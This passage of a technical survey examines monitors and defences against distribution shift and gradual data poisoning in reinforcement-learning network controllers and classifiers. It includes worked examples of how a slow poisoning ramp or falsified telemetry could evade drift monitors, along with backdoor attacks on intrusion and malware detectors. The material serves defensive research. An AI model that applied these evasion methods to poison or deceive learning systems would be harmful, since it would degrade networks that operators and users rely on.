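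Between 5 and 6 p.m. the distance was 0.069, and the average travel time was 635 seconds, compared with 74 seconds in the training hour. Heavier traffic also contributed to the increase, so Tonguz and Taschin varied the shares and the number of vehicles separately in 91 artificial scenarios. On average, travel time rose by 42% (about 50% in the paper's summary) for each increase of 0.02 in the distance, and by 76% for each additional 500 vehicles an hour. They suggest that an operator could stop using the learner at a distance of 0.04, where travel time roughly doubles.

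The paper gives two inconsistent scales for these distances. The main text describes seven levels of shift from 0 to 0.6, which would be 0.1 apart, while an appendix about the same experiments uses steps of 0.02 up to 0.12. The 42% figure applies to a shift of 0.02 only if the second scale is correct.

A shift of 0.02 is also hard to detect quickly. The training hour had 3,978 vehicles, or about 330 every five minutes. If vehicles chose independently among eight equally common movements, each movement's share would have a standard deviation of 0.018 over five minutes and 0.005 over an hour. A point-in-time test on five-minute windows therefore could not easily distinguish a harmful shift from noise, while a sequential test could combine evidence from several windows.

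A frozen policy cannot adjust to such a shift, but a learner called MetaLight can. It starts with a base model trained on many traffic patterns, then adapts that model to a new pattern with a small amount of new data. *The Distribution Shift Problem in Transportation Networks using Reinforcement Learning and AI* (Taschin, Lazraq and colleagues, 2025) compares MetaLight with models trained from scratch for each new pattern, and measures the shift by the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the shares of vehicles in the training and test traffic.

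In artificial traffic, MetaLight's travel times were about 5% longer than those of the retrained models in three of five tests, 12% longer in the fourth, and 22% longer in the fifth, where the divergence was 0.209. Its performance stayed about the same up to a divergence of 0.12. With recorded traffic, MetaLight beat the retrained model or came within a second of it in five of six tests, and was nine seconds slower in the other.

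Adapting MetaLight took about two minutes, while training a new model took two hours. Fast adaptation would also shorten the time an operator has to find false reports before the controller learns from them. Neither road-traffic study tested a live monitor.

### Errors in a learned model of the environment

A monitor can predict what should happen next and measure the error, instead of testing inputs by themselves. Danesh and Fern (2021), in *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection*, built one that predicts a system's next states from its current and earlier ones. Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning*, describe a later monitor by Haider and colleagues that also accounts for the learner's actions.

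In Haider and colleagues' monitor, a group of neural networks learns from the training environment to predict the next state from the current state and action. After deployment, the monitor compares each prediction with the actual next state and scores the difference. The learned model serves as a fixed reference. The monitor is a point-in-time detector because its alarm rule tests each step's score separately. The operator decides how to respond to an alarm.

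Haider and colleagues tested their monitor on simulated robots and other control tasks, with changes such as different gravity or a multiplied speed for a robot's parts. It did better than Danesh and Fern's monitor in almost all of these tests. When the change was noise added to the observations, the two monitors did about equally well.

Nasvytis and colleagues argue that these tests were too easy because the noise at each step was independent of the noise before it. A dirty camera lens, by contrast, causes the same kind of error in one image after another. They created noise in which each value depends on the last:

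Y(t) = φY(t − 1) + ε(t)

Here ε(t) is new random noise. With φ = 0.95 and a standard deviation of 1 for ε, Y has a standard deviation of 3.2 but typically changes by only about 1 between steps. A model that predicts each observation from the previous one therefore misses most of the error, because the previous observation already contains it. The existing monitors did not detect such anomalies in the experiments.

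Nasvytis and colleagues' own monitor, DEXTER, calculates many features of a series of observations, such as its peaks, median and correlation over time. It then scores the combination using isolation forests, a method for finding unusual data points. DEXTER detected anomalies more reliably than the earlier monitors, and adding a CUSUM rule to accumulate the scores greatly reduced the number of steps it needed to detect them.

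Predicting one step ahead would also make gradual poisoning hard to detect. Suppose a monitor predicts a queue's next delay reading by adding the expected change to the current reading. If an attacker adds 5 ms to both readings, the prediction and the next reading both rise by 5 ms, so the error does not change. If the attacker instead increases the false delay by 0.005 ms per reading, this adds only 0.005 ms to each error, which CUSUM's usual allowance would cancel.

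The model in this example never changes, but its predictions follow the attack. Predictions also followed the attack when Urbina and colleagues tested models that predicted a signal only from its own past.

Monitors can also raise false alarms. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a learned model's errors usually grow late in a sequence. A monitor can mistake this normal increase for an anomaly.

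### Falling rewards

Greenberg and Mannor (2020), in *Detecting Rewards Deterioration in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, developed a test that needs only the rewards, without a model of the environment or access to the policy. It assumes a fixed policy whose work divides into episodes, which in a network could be days. The test compares new rewards with those from a reference set of episodes recorded in normal operation. Greenberg and Mannor used up to 10,000 reference episodes, but 300 gave reasonable results for a simulated running robot.

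Rewards are more informative at some times of an episode than at others, so the test calculates a weighted sum of them. The weights are 1ᵀΣ⁻¹, where 1 is a vector of ones and Σ is the covariance matrix of the rewards at different times. For example, suppose an operator measures delay once at night and once in the evening, and the two measurements are uncorrelated, with variances of 1 ms² and 9 ms². The night measurement then gets nine times the weight. If both delays rise by 1 ms, their plain average rises by 0.63 standard deviations and the weighted sum by 1.05.

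The test raises an alarm when the weighted sum falls below a threshold, which can happen before an episode ends. Greenberg and Mannor set the threshold by repeatedly drawing episodes at random from the reference and calculating how low the sum falls by chance. A similar method limits the probability of a false alarm over a chosen number of episodes when the test runs continuously.

In three simulated control tasks, the test detected falling rewards faster and more often than three alternative tests, sometimes by orders of magnitude. An operator could respond by taking manual control, retraining the learner or stopping it. If an attack were limited to the evenings, an operator could use a variant of the test designed for drops in only part of an episode.

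With its fixed reference, this test would eventually detect the ramp on the two-path router, because false delays on path A lower the reported reward. An attacker who can falsify the reports on path B could avoid detection by making B look faster instead. If B's reported delay falls from 25 ms to just under 20 ms, the router switches to B. The reported reward stays near −20, although packets now take 25 ms. Greenberg and Mannor note that their setup can also look for improvements, but the reported reward hardly changes here, so only an independent measurement of delay would reveal the loss.

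An operator who looks only at average rewards can also miss a decline. In *Assessing the Impact of Distribution Shift on Reinforcement Learning Performance*, Fujimoto, Suetterlein and colleagues (2024) give a hypothetical example of three learners with the same average score, one of which starts highest and finishes lowest. They recommend plotting scores over time and forecasting the trend with a 99% prediction interval as a way to compare learners, not as a detector.

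### A combined index for radio slicing

Ameur, Brik and Ksentini, in *Uncertainty-Aware Zero-Touch Drift Management for Trustworthy DRL in 5G/6G Networks*, combined several kinds of evidence in a monitor for mobile networks. Their Composite Drift Index is

D = ⅓D_KPI + ⅓D_SA + ⅓I · D_U

D_KPI is the Mahalanobis distance between current service measures, such as throughput and delay, and their reference, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. D_SA is the square root of the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the current mix of states and actions and the reference mix. D_U is the change in the controller's average uncertainty, also rescaled.

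The factor I is 1 when D_KPI or D_SA exceeds its own threshold, and also at regular intervals. Otherwise it is 0, so the monitor does not have to calculate the uncertainty every time.

The uncertainty comes from evidential learning, in which a neural network estimates how much evidence supports each output. For K possible actions with evidence strengths α₁ to α_K, the uncertainty is K divided by the sum of the strengths. Three actions with strengths of 20, 6 and 4 give an uncertainty of 3/30 = 0.1, and strengths of 2, 2 and 2 give 0.5.

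In the slicing experiments, the actions were continuous amounts of capacity, so Ameur and colleagues used a different formula, β/(α − 1), where α and β are outputs of the neural network. They interpret this score as a measure of the controller's lack of knowledge, but they also describe it as an expected variance, which normally measures randomness in the data. Noisier traffic could therefore raise the score even under conditions the controller had trained in.

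The first reference comes from the end of training. When D exceeds a threshold, the system switches to a fixed rule and retrains the controller on a mix of old reference data and new samples. Ameur and colleagues tested the detection but left more advanced ways of handling drift to later work.

The test controllers divided a base station's capacity among the same three kinds of slice that Tashman and Cherkaoui used in their jamming study. Ameur and colleagues tried three reinforcement-learning algorithms and introduced a sudden, lasting change in conditions. With all three algorithms, the index rose sharply and soon crossed its threshold. They also compared the index with three earlier monitors, which they adapted to the slicing task.

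| Monitor | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composite Drift Index | 0.906 | 0.886 | 0.926 |
| Learned dynamics, after Haider and colleagues | 0.812 | 0.762 | 0.832 |
| Prediction of the controller's actions | 0.722 | 0.792 | 0.632 |
| Rewards, after Greenberg and Mannor | 0.698 | 0.568 | 0.868 |

Precision is the share of alarms that were correct, and recall is the share of drift that the monitor detected. The reward monitor detected most of the drift, but 43% of its alarms were false. Ameur and colleagues consider it poorly suited to networks because a network's work does not divide into episodes. The accuracy improvement of up to 23.4% stated in the paper's summary matches none of the differences in the table, in percentage points or relative terms.

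Precision also depends on how common drift is. The index's three scores imply that drift was present in about half of the test data and that the index flagged about 11% of the drift-free data. If drift were present in only 1% of the data and the index's detection and false-alarm rates stayed the same, about 92% of the alarms would be false. An operator would probably have to raise the threshold, which would make small shifts harder to detect.

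### How the index could absorb a slow attack

The main test used a sudden and persistent change, so it does not show how the index responds to gradual change. The algorithm updates all its references with current data whenever it has not flagged drift. This helps the monitor keep up with normal changes in traffic, and Ameur and colleagues criticise earlier monitors for causing false alarms with fixed thresholds. However, updating could also allow a slow attack to become part of the reference. This is an inference from the algorithm, not a measured result.

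For example, suppose delay on path A is the only service measure, with a standard deviation of 1 ms, and each report that raises no alarm moves the reference mean a hundredth of the way towards the reported delay. The hundredth is an assumption, because the paper does not specify how much weight new data get. Under the ramp of 0.005 ms per report, the reference mean eventually trails the reports by about 0.5 ms. After 1,000 reports, the false delay reaches 5 ms, and the reports are on average 5 standard deviations from the original reference but only 0.90 from the updated one, compared with 0.80 for honest reports.

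The score for states and actions could miss a gradual change in the same way. Suppose a slicing controller favours the mobile-data slice in half of its decisions, and poisoned reports raise that share to 80% in steps of one percentage point. D_SA would reach 0.23 if the monitor kept the original mix as its reference, but would never exceed 0.01 if the monitor updated its reference after every step.

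A controller that chooses between two options may still change its behaviour abruptly. If the two-path router picks a path at random 5% of the time, it sends 97.5% of its packets over path A before the switch and 2.5% afterwards. D_SA then jumps to 0.76, close to its maximum of 0.83. The jump could well trigger an alarm, but the router would already be using the slower path.

Monitoring uncertainty might not give an earlier warning. The reference for uncertainty moves too, and an online-learning controller trains on the false reports, so it may become more certain of them as they accumulate. The thresholds for D_KPI and D_SA also follow recent values, so a slow rise in those scores may not trigger an extra check of uncertainty, though the regular checks would still take place.

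An alarm could also lead the system to learn from the attack, because the retraining data include recent samples. If false reports caused the alarm, those samples contain them. The fixed rule would keep the network running in the meantime, but the operator would have to remove the false reports before retraining. To measure these effects, researchers could run the same ramp twice, once updating the references and once keeping the original ones.

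### Which shifts each monitor can detect

*A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) classifies a shift by which part of the interaction between learner and environment has changed. The first column below lists the five parts. The paper does not classify monitors, so the last two columns are inferences from how the monitors work.

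| What changes | Example in a network | Evidence that could reveal it | What could hide it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The starting state | A day begins with far more traffic than in training | Inputs | A reference that has absorbed similar days |
| How the learner observes the state | A compromised host reports a false load | Inputs; prediction errors if the false value jumps | False values within the normal range |
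| How the system carries out the policy | An operator compresses the neural network, which changes some decisions | Actions | Changes that affect few decisions |
| How the environment responds | An attacker on path A delays every packet | Inputs, prediction errors, rewards | A slow change, if the monitor predicts only one step ahead |
| How the system produces the reward | False reports make path B look faster | Rewards, if they fall | Reported rewards that stay level or rise |

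False telemetry often changes how a learner observes the state. Wibowo and colleagues compared selected studies on robustness and adaptation and found that none tested this kind of shift. An example in their paper shows how such a shift can escape an input monitor. A learner starts on the left with probability 0.7, and its camera shows the correct side. Later it starts on the left with probability 0.3, but the camera image is mirrored, so the learner still observes "left" 70% of the time.

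A network attacker could do something similar by reversing reports of whether a link is busy at the moment the traffic pattern reverses. The share of "busy" reports would stay the same, but the controller would send packets onto the busy link. Independently measured delays would reveal the error.

The size of a shift is also a poor guide to its harm unless the operator knows what has changed. Wibowo and colleagues reanalysed published results for a simulated running robot. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.10 reduced the robot's score by 84% when it affected observations and by 34% when it affected actions. When the noise affected rewards during training, the resulting policy scored 18% higher than one trained without it. That reward noise averaged zero, unlike a poisoning attack that biases rewards consistently in one direction.

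Wibowo and colleagues also distinguish shifts by whether they occur between training and deployment, while the learner is interacting with its environment, or both. The video and reward experiments tested policies that stopped learning before the shift. An online-learning controller can encounter a shift while it is still learning, and its own updates then change the data as well.

In this taxonomy, changes that a learner makes to its own policy do not count as distribution shift, but a monitor of states and actions cannot tell them apart from other changes. If a controller correctly learns to use a faster path, its mix of states and actions changes and D_SA rises, even though conditions outside the controller have not changed. The operator can either accept false alarms whenever the controller learns something useful or keep updating the reference to match the controller's behavior, which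 would also let a slow attack shift the reference.

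## Experiments on defences that limit what a learner absorbs

A controller that adapts to real changes in its network also adapts to false ones, because both reach it as telemetry. If an operator makes it adapt less, it also responds more slowly to real congestion and failures. Defences try to improve on this trade-off by separating false changes from real ones or by limiting how much a telemetry report can change what the controller learns.

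### Retraining on the attack

Many systems that learn from a stream of data retrain when a monitor detects a change. Korycki and Krawczyk describe the usual procedure in *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining*. At a first warning, the system starts saving recent samples and training a new model on them in the background. If the change grows large enough for a full alarm, the new model replaces the old one. As with the Composite Drift Index for radio slicing, the saved samples include any false data that caused the alarm.

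Suppose the operator of the two-path router treats every CUSUM alarm as ordinary drift and takes the average of the last 50 reports as the new reference. Without noise, the first alarm comes at sample 145 of the ramp, and the reference moves from 20 to 20.6 ms. The next alarm comes about 120 samples later, and the reference moves to 21.2 ms. The monitor correctly raises eight alarms before the router switches to path B, but the attack continues because the operator resets the reference after each one.

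An attacker can also poison the data during a real change. If path A slows to 30 ms and the attacker keeps reporting 20 ms, the router receives contradictory evidence and adapts late or not at all.

Alarms may also be mostly unrelated to the poisoning. *Online AutoML* (2026) ran a common drift detector on data from internet-connected devices in which an attacker had changed some labels. The alarms did not clearly coincide with the altered samples, and the paper warns against treating an alarm as proof of poisoning.

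### Telling false changes from real ones

Korycki and Krawczyk divide attacks on data streams into poisoned instances and poisoned concepts. Poisoned instances are separate corrupted samples, such as scattered delay reports with wrong values. They don't usually trigger a drift alarm, but they make it harder for the learner to adapt to a real change. A poisoned concept is a set of false samples that fit together, such as delay reports that together look like a congested path. It can cause a false drift alarm, and outlier filters tend to miss it because the samples are consistent with each other.

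The detector uses a restricted Boltzmann machine, a small neural network that learns to reproduce its inputs. For each batch of samples, the detector measures the reproduction error and updates its estimate of the trend in that error. It signals drift if the trend in one batch does not help to predict the trend in the next. Two additions protect the network's own training. One reduces the influence of extreme samples, and the other models noise in each input and switches off inputs that look corrupted.

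Korycki and Krawczyk tested the robust detector on twelve data streams of 1 million to 9.6 million samples each. The task was classification, a form of supervised learning. They changed the labels of 5% to 25% of the samples in one experiment and inserted 10 to 100 false concepts of 250 samples each in another. They compared the detector with five existing ones by the accuracy of a classifier that relied on each for its retraining. With the existing detectors, accuracy fell steeply as the attacks grew, and according to the paper the false concepts eventually pushed it below random guessing. The robust detector ranked first on all twelve streams under both attacks. Reducing the influence of extreme samples helped more against changed labels, and the noise model helped more against false concepts.

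The numbers behind this ranking are hard to interpret. The paper defines its robustness score as the share of performance lost, so lower scores should be better, but in its tables higher scores count as better. The damage is also surprisingly large for the amount of poison. A hundred false concepts make up 2.5% of the shortest streams and 0.3% of the longest, so the classifiers must have kept making errors through long runs of clean data.

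None of the attacks was gradual. Korycki and Krawczyk's design assumes that real drift becomes more established over time, while attacks come and go and affect few samples. Gradual poisoning violates this assumption, because a ramp that continues for weeks fits their description of real drift. It also produces a steady trend, which helps to predict the next batch, so the detector might not signal it at all.

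In *Backdoor Attacks During Retraining of Machine Learning Models*, Yudin, Reddy and colleagues (2024) instead look for poison in individual samples. Their attacker plants a backdoor in an intrusion detector, a classifier that separates malicious network traffic from harmless traffic. The attacker adds a trigger to some harmless training samples and leaves their labels correct. The classifier later accepts malicious traffic that contains the trigger.

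The defence replaces parts of a sample with values from other samples and measures how much the classifier's output changes. If the sample contains a trigger, the replacements are likely to break it and change the output sharply. The output should change less for a clean but unfamiliar sample, and least for a familiar one.

One test used Gmail traffic, which the classifier had never seen, to represent natural drift. At a moderate level of noise, the classifier's output changed by about 225% for poisoned samples, 150% for Gmail and 25% to 75% for familiar traffic. Across eight poisoned classifiers, the best threshold for rejecting a sample was a change of 140% to 160%, which might also reject many legitimate Gmail samples. When traffic from the Tinba botnet represented drift instead, poisoned samples still stood out, but the method could not tell Tinba from familiar traffic. DUBIOUS, an earlier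 poison detector, made errors on 32% of samples when tested on familiar and poisoned traffic, and on 72% when Gmail was included, so drift can greatly increase the error rate of a defence designed only for poison.

This method works only by disrupting a trigger, and a slightly inflated delay report doesn't contain one. The router corrects for a tenth of every deviation, so adding noise changes its response to false and accurate reports by the same amount.

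An attacker can also target the drift detector. In *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026) studied a defender who uses one model to classify software as malicious or harmless and another to find samples unlike the training data. Each month, analysts inspect the 500 most unusual of several thousand samples. To succeed, a malicious program must be classified as harmless and stay out of those 500.

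The attacker knew a random tenth of the training data and used it to build substitute models. In the poisoning tests, the attacker added a trigger to harmless programs, which entered the training set with correct labels. More poison usually makes an attack on a classifier more effective, but it could make an attack on the two models together less effective. The drift detector CADE compresses each sample to a few numbers and measures its distance from the centre of each class. As poisoned samples accumulated, there was too little room near the harmless centre to represent them all, so CADE moved samples with the trigger further away, where they looked unusual. Large changes to malicious programs could backfire in the same way even without poisoning.

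These results agree with the frog-boiling experiments, in which the largest steps failed. They also show that the outcome depends on how the monitor measures distance, because large changes that hurt the attacker against CADE could work well against another detector, Transcendent. Yang and colleagues tested only one round of retraining, so their experiments don't show whether an attacker could do better by spreading the poison over several rounds.

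### Why retraining works better in intrusion detection

Research on intrusion detection appears to contradict the frog-boiling results. Rivas and Piplai (2026), in *Contrastive Adversarial Agents for Intentional Drift Induction in Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, state that retraining works when attacks change gradually and often fails when several attackers cause abrupt, varied changes. They tested only the claim about abrupt, varied changes.

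The attackers are reinforcement learners that modify malicious packets until a classifier accepts them. Training rewards each attacker for succeeding and for using different modifications from the others. After each attack, the defender retrains the classifier. Four successive attackers reduced the classifier's accuracy to 89%, 35%, 7% and 4%. Each retraining restored it to between 88% and 98% but did not prepare the classifier for the next attack.

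Variety among the attackers may not have caused the failures. When a single attacker struck three times in a row, accuracy fell to 89%, 32% and 5%, almost the same as with different attackers. The experiments also did not include a slowly changing attacker for comparison.

An earlier study, *Adapting Under Fire* (Rivas, Saika and colleagues, 2025), provides the evidence that retraining can keep up with attacks. An attacker and a defender took turns learning over 120 batches of traffic. On one dataset, the first attack cut accuracy from 97% to 64%. After the defender had retrained, the next attack cut it only from 92% to 78%. Two or three rounds of retraining, with 25 to 30 samples per round, were enough to raise accuracy by about 30%. On a second dataset, from household devices, accuracy after an attack was about 68% whether or not the defender had retrained.

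Two differences explain most of the apparent contradiction. First, the attackers in these studies want to get malicious packets past the classifier and gain nothing if the packets enter its training data, whereas a frog-boiling attacker wants the false samples in the training data. Second, the defenders in these studies have security analysts who label some packets correctly, so each detected attack becomes a useful example. Nobody labels the positions that nodes claim in a coordinate system or the delays that clients report to a router, so the learner accepts whatever passes its filter.

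Rivas and colleagues also tried retraining without analysts, by treating the classifier's own confident predictions as correct labels. This method had the lowest average score of the four they tested, −4.66, compared with 0.22 for asking analysts about the most uncertain samples. The score combined gains in accuracy with a penalty for the data used, so it does not isolate the effect of wrong labels. The defender used this method less and less during training.

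A learner that receives correct labels handles gradual change more easily than an abrupt attack, because each retraining has only a small change to catch up with, while an abrupt attack does its damage before the labels arrive. Without correct labels, a filter can reject an abrupt attack but lets a gradual one into the training data. A reinforcement learner resembles a learner without correct labels if its rewards come from telemetry that an attacker can bias. Even correct labels are not a complete defence, because the backdoor attacks on malware detectors used correctly labelled samples.

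### Limiting each update

A learner can also limit the influence of every report without deciding which ones are false. The two-path router could clip the deviation x − D at 1 ms in either direction before each update, so that a report of 80 ms has no more effect than one of 21 ms. It could instead replace D with the median of the last 101 reports, since medians are also the basis of the traffic detector ANTIDOTE. A third option is to cap how far D may move in a given period, for example at 0.25 ms per 100 reports.

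The table compares these options using the earlier settings, with 1 ms of noise and a 5 ms gap between the paths. In the second column, the attacker controls every report on path A.

| Update rule | Reports until the ramp causes a switch | Estimate if 30% of reports are 50 ms too high | Reports until the router leaves a path that really slows to 30 ms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, α = 0.1 | 1,009 | 35 ms | 7 |
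| Deviation clipped at 1 ms | about 1,014 | 20.7 ms | about 50 |
| Median of the last 101 | about 1,050 | 20.6 ms | about 51 |
| At most 0.25 ms per 100 reports | about 2,000 | 35 ms, after 6,000 reports | about 2,000 |

Clipping and medians protect well against an attacker who controls a minority of the reports, however large the false values are. Neither protects much against an attacker who gradually shifts all the reports, because the average deviation is only 0.05 ms and clipping rarely removes it. Both rules also make the router about seven times slower to leave a path that has actually failed.

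The cap on movement is the only one of these rules that slows the ramp substantially, and it slows every real change by at least as much. A cap of 1 ms per 100 reports would not affect the ramp, yet the router would need 500 reports to leave the failed path. Some reinforcement-learning algorithms, such as PPO, limit how much a policy changes in one update to keep training stable. Limiting each update does not limit the total change over many updates, so an operator who wants to contain gradual poisoning also has to limit the total change from a fixed starting point.

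### Learners with proven limits

Several robust versions of Q-learning use a trimmed mean, which works much like clipping. In the form described in *Robust Asynchronous Q-Learning under Reward and State Corruption via Batching* (2026), the learner splits a batch of samples in half. It uses one half to choose a lower and an upper cutoff. In the other half, it moves any value outside the cutoffs to the nearest one, then averages that half.

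If 10% of the reports on path A are 50 ms too high, an ordinary average is 5 ms too high. With cutoffs at the 15th and 85th percentiles, the error falls to about 0.2 ms. But if the attacker controls 30% of the reports, the upper cutoff is a false value, and the cutoffs no longer protect the average.

The learner needs a good estimate of how much corruption to expect. *Robust Q-Learning under Corrupted Rewards* (2024) requires the corrupted fraction ε as an input. Its trimmed mean limits the error to a multiple of √ε times the standard deviation of the noise, plus a term that shrinks as samples accumulate. Halving the corruption term in this limit would require cutting the corrupted fraction to a quarter.

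*Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-Learning with Near-Optimal Rates* (2025) extends the method to a learner that observes one state and action at a time, as a network controller does. The algorithm keeps a history of rewards for each state-action pair and calculates a trimmed mean from it. The trimmed mean can still be far off when there are few samples, so the algorithm waits through an initial period and limits extreme estimates with a threshold that adapts over time. Its convergence rate is close to the best possible.

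The growing history makes the learner slow to adapt. If the router has 10,000 old reports of about 20 ms and path A really slows to 30 ms, it needs about 10,000 new reports before its average reaches 25 ms. Discarding old reports would speed up adaptation but also help an attacker, as with the centroid detector.

The limit on the attacker's share is just as restrictive. The 2026 version assumes that each sample has the same independent chance of corruption, but an attacker on path A can delay every packet there and none on path B. *Addressing The Devastating Effects Of Single-Task Data Poisoning In Exemplar-Free Continual Learning* (2025) makes a related objection for systems that learn a sequence of tasks. Most standard defences assume an attacker poisons a small fraction of the training data, but someone who controls one task's data may poison most of what the system sees at that time.

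Other algorithms have guarantees that depend on the total corruption, C, instead of the share. Lykouris and colleagues studied this for reinforcement learning in *Corruption-robust exploration in episodic reinforcement learning* (2019). These guarantees bound the learner's regret (the reward it loses compared with the best policy) by an amount that grows with C. If an attacker falsifies 100 reports out of a million, the average loss per decision is negligible in the long run.

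Gradual poisoning undermines such a guarantee because the corruption keeps accumulating. If the attacker adds a small bias to every report, C grows at least in proportion to time, whether it counts the false reports or adds up their sizes. The bound then allows a loss on every decision. A lasting real change has a similar effect because the theory measures corruption against one fixed environment, so accurate reports that a path has become slower also count as corruption.

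*Improved Corruption Robust Algorithms for Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (2021) explains why these problems are harder than their bandit equivalents. An attacker can corrupt only the rewards in a bandit problem, but in reinforcement learning can also corrupt which states the learner's actions appear to lead to. The paper states that the exploration step in its algorithm is computationally inefficient.

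*Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2026) reaches a comparable limit for systems that learn one task after another. It characterises attacks by the number of poisoned tasks, the size of the poisoning in each, and whether the poison has a consistent direction. With its defence, which verifies data from task to task, the learner converges to the right answer if the number of poisoned tasks grows more slowly than the total number of tasks. An attack that poisons every day's data a little does not meet this condition. The survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) lists gradual poisoning over several learning cycles as a subject for future research.

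### Defending against an attacker who adapts

*Online Defense Strategies for Reinforcement Learning Against Adaptive Reward Poisoning* (Nika, Singla and Radanovic, 2023) places no limit on how much the attacker can change the rewards. In each round, the defender receives a complete set of poisoned rewards and computes a policy from them. The attacker then sees that policy and adjusts the next attack. This setup would fit a controller retrained nightly better than a router that updates after every packet.

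In the experiments, the attacker changes the rewards just enough to make a chosen policy beat similar policies by some margin. The defender knows this method but not the margin, so it guesses one, works out which true rewards could have produced the poisoned ones, and picks the policy that does best in the worst case across those rewards. After each round, the defender learns how well its policy really performed and gradually favours the guesses that have worked best.

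The guarantee limits the defender's regret, which is how much worse it does over all rounds than a defender who used the best single guess throughout. With N possible guesses and T rounds, regret grows no faster than √(TN ln N), and no defence can improve on the √T when the true rewards may change arbitrarily. If the true rewards instead vary randomly around fixed averages, and the defender sees both them and the attacker's strategy after each round, regret grows more slowly, and only with log T against an attack of constant strength.

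Corruption can still do harm, even though the guarantee has no corruption budget. The best guess may lead to a worse policy than clean rewards would, and the regret doesn't include this loss. Finding the best guess can also take a long time. With 20 guesses and scores between 0 and 1, the bound, without its constant factor, is 0.77 per round after 100 rounds and 0.08 after 10,000. With nightly retraining, 100 rounds take more than three months, and the bound still allows most of the score to be lost.

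Nika and colleagues tested the method on three small synthetic tasks. In a navigation task with nine states, the attacker's policy scored −0.26 and the best possible policy scored 0.45. Over 10,000 rounds, an undefended learner and one that always used the same guess kept losing reward at a steady rate, while the adaptive defender's losses levelled off. With random rewards and the fuller feedback, the defender needed fewer than 100 rounds.

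They also proved that weaker defences can lose a constant amount per round. This can happen to a defender who ignores the poisoned rewards and learns only from past results, and to one who doesn't know which of two methods the attacker is using. A network operator rarely knows the attacker's method. The operator would also need the true score after every round, which telemetry that an attacker can bias does not provide.

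### Trusted probes, comparison policies and rollback

An operator could approximate the true score by sending trusted probes, which are test packets whose delay the operator measures with equipment outside the attacker's control. None of the defence studies above tested such probes on a learning network controller. The closest experiment used Veracity, the coordinate system in which other nodes checked each claim. The checks failed partly because the attack was also moving the coordinates of the nodes doing the checking.

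Suppose the operator of the two-path router regularly compares the average of 25 probes on path A with the estimate D. The difference varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 0.3 ms, so an alarm set at three standard deviations goes off when D is about 0.9 ms too high. The ramp reaches that point near sample 190, more than 800 samples before the switch. Slowing the ramp doesn't help the attacker, because the check measures the total error in D rather than its latest change. Evening traffic causes few false alarms because it delays probes and ordinary packets alike.

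Probes can mislead the operator if an attacker on the path recognises them and delays only the other packets. The probes then show 20 ms while users wait longer, and the operator may wrongly dismiss honest reports. Probes therefore have to look like ordinary traffic. They also use capacity, and a controller with thousands of paths would need many of them.

A frozen comparison policy is a saved copy of an earlier policy that handles a small share of the traffic. After the ramp makes the router switch, packets under the live policy take 25 ms over path B, while those under the frozen policy still take 20 ms over path A. Ten trusted measurements of each would be enough to reveal the difference. This comparison tolerates real change well. If path A slows to 30 ms, the frozen policy does worse than the live one, so the operator has no reason to suspect the live policy.

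The comparison fails if it relies on poisoned telemetry. At the moment of the switch, the false reports show path A's delay as just above 25 ms, so the frozen policy appears slightly worse than the live one. Even with trusted measurements, the comparison reveals the harm only after the live policy has changed its decisions. It also sends some users over a path that may be out of date. It therefore suits a controller that changes its decisions gradually better than a router that moves all its traffic at once.

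Once an operator finds an attack, they can roll back to a model saved before it began, but finding a clean copy is difficult. The last time CUSUM's total was zero gives an estimate of when the attack began, but on the ramp this is about sample 100, when D is already almost 0.5 ms too high. An operator who keeps only a few recent copies may have no clean one left after weeks of gradual poisoning.

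Rollback also doesn't stop the false reports. If D returns to 20 ms and the attacker adds 6 ms to each report, the router switches again after 18 reports. The operator therefore has to block or correct the reports first, or use a fixed fallback rule in the meantime. For the two-path router, rollback adds little because a few clean reports would repair the estimate anyway. Rollback could help more with a neural network that does not quickly forget false data, but restoring an old copy also discards everything the network has correctly learned since that copy was saved.

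## Observations of deployed networks

The defences above matter most for networks whose controllers keep learning after deployment. Published accounts of production systems mostly describe a more cautious practice, in which operators train the controller before deployment and then stop updating it.

### Which learners run in production

The fullest recent example comes from advertising. *Reinforcement Learning for Controller Parameters in the Auto-Bidding System at Pinterest* (2026) describes a system that adjusts advertisers' bids every few seconds. A Q-network, a neural network that replaces the Q table, chooses the settings for an ordinary controller. Pinterest retrains the network periodically on logged results. The live bidder looks up the settings in a table instead of running the network, so false data in the log can't affect bids until the next retraining. Pinterest also reserves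 part of each campaign's budget for random settings, so the log continues to include settings that the current policy avoids.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) finds a similar pattern in other industries, where companies confine reinforcement learning to a narrow component and keep the surrounding controller. In one case, developers train the policy from logs and test each new version on a small share of live traffic before launching it more widely.

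The evidence points to even less learning in service in networks. According to *Reinforcement Learning: From Algorithms To Foundation Models* (2026), in a chapter based on a 2022 paper, state-of-the-art load balancers use hand-written rules because they must handle many packets with little delay. Reinforcement learning is also difficult because a load balancer cannot observe the size of each task or the true load on each server. *NetRL* (2026) presents a reinforcement learner for network decisions such as video quality, but tests it only in simulation and leaves production workloads to future work. Its video model stayed frozen during tests on unfamiliar connection speeds.

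Some designs fall between a frozen policy and online learning. *State-Augmented Learning for Post-Deployment Adaptation of Coexisting O-RAN Applications* (2026) proposes a radio controller that keeps its trained energy-saving policy but adjusts one of the policy's inputs, λ, from live measurements:

λ ← λ · exp(α(V − V\*)/V\*)

V is the measured loss of service quality, V\* is the loss the operator accepts, and a higher λ makes the policy protect service more. If an attacker makes V 20% smaller than the true loss, the rule settles where 0.8 times the true loss equals V\*, so the true loss is 25% above the target. The result is the same whether the attacker introduces the error over an hour or a year. But the attacker can change only λ, and only within its fixed range.

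None of these works describes a production network whose reinforcement-learning controller updates itself on live traffic. They cover too few systems to show how common such controllers are, and operators don't publicly describe every system they run.

### How networks drift without an attacker

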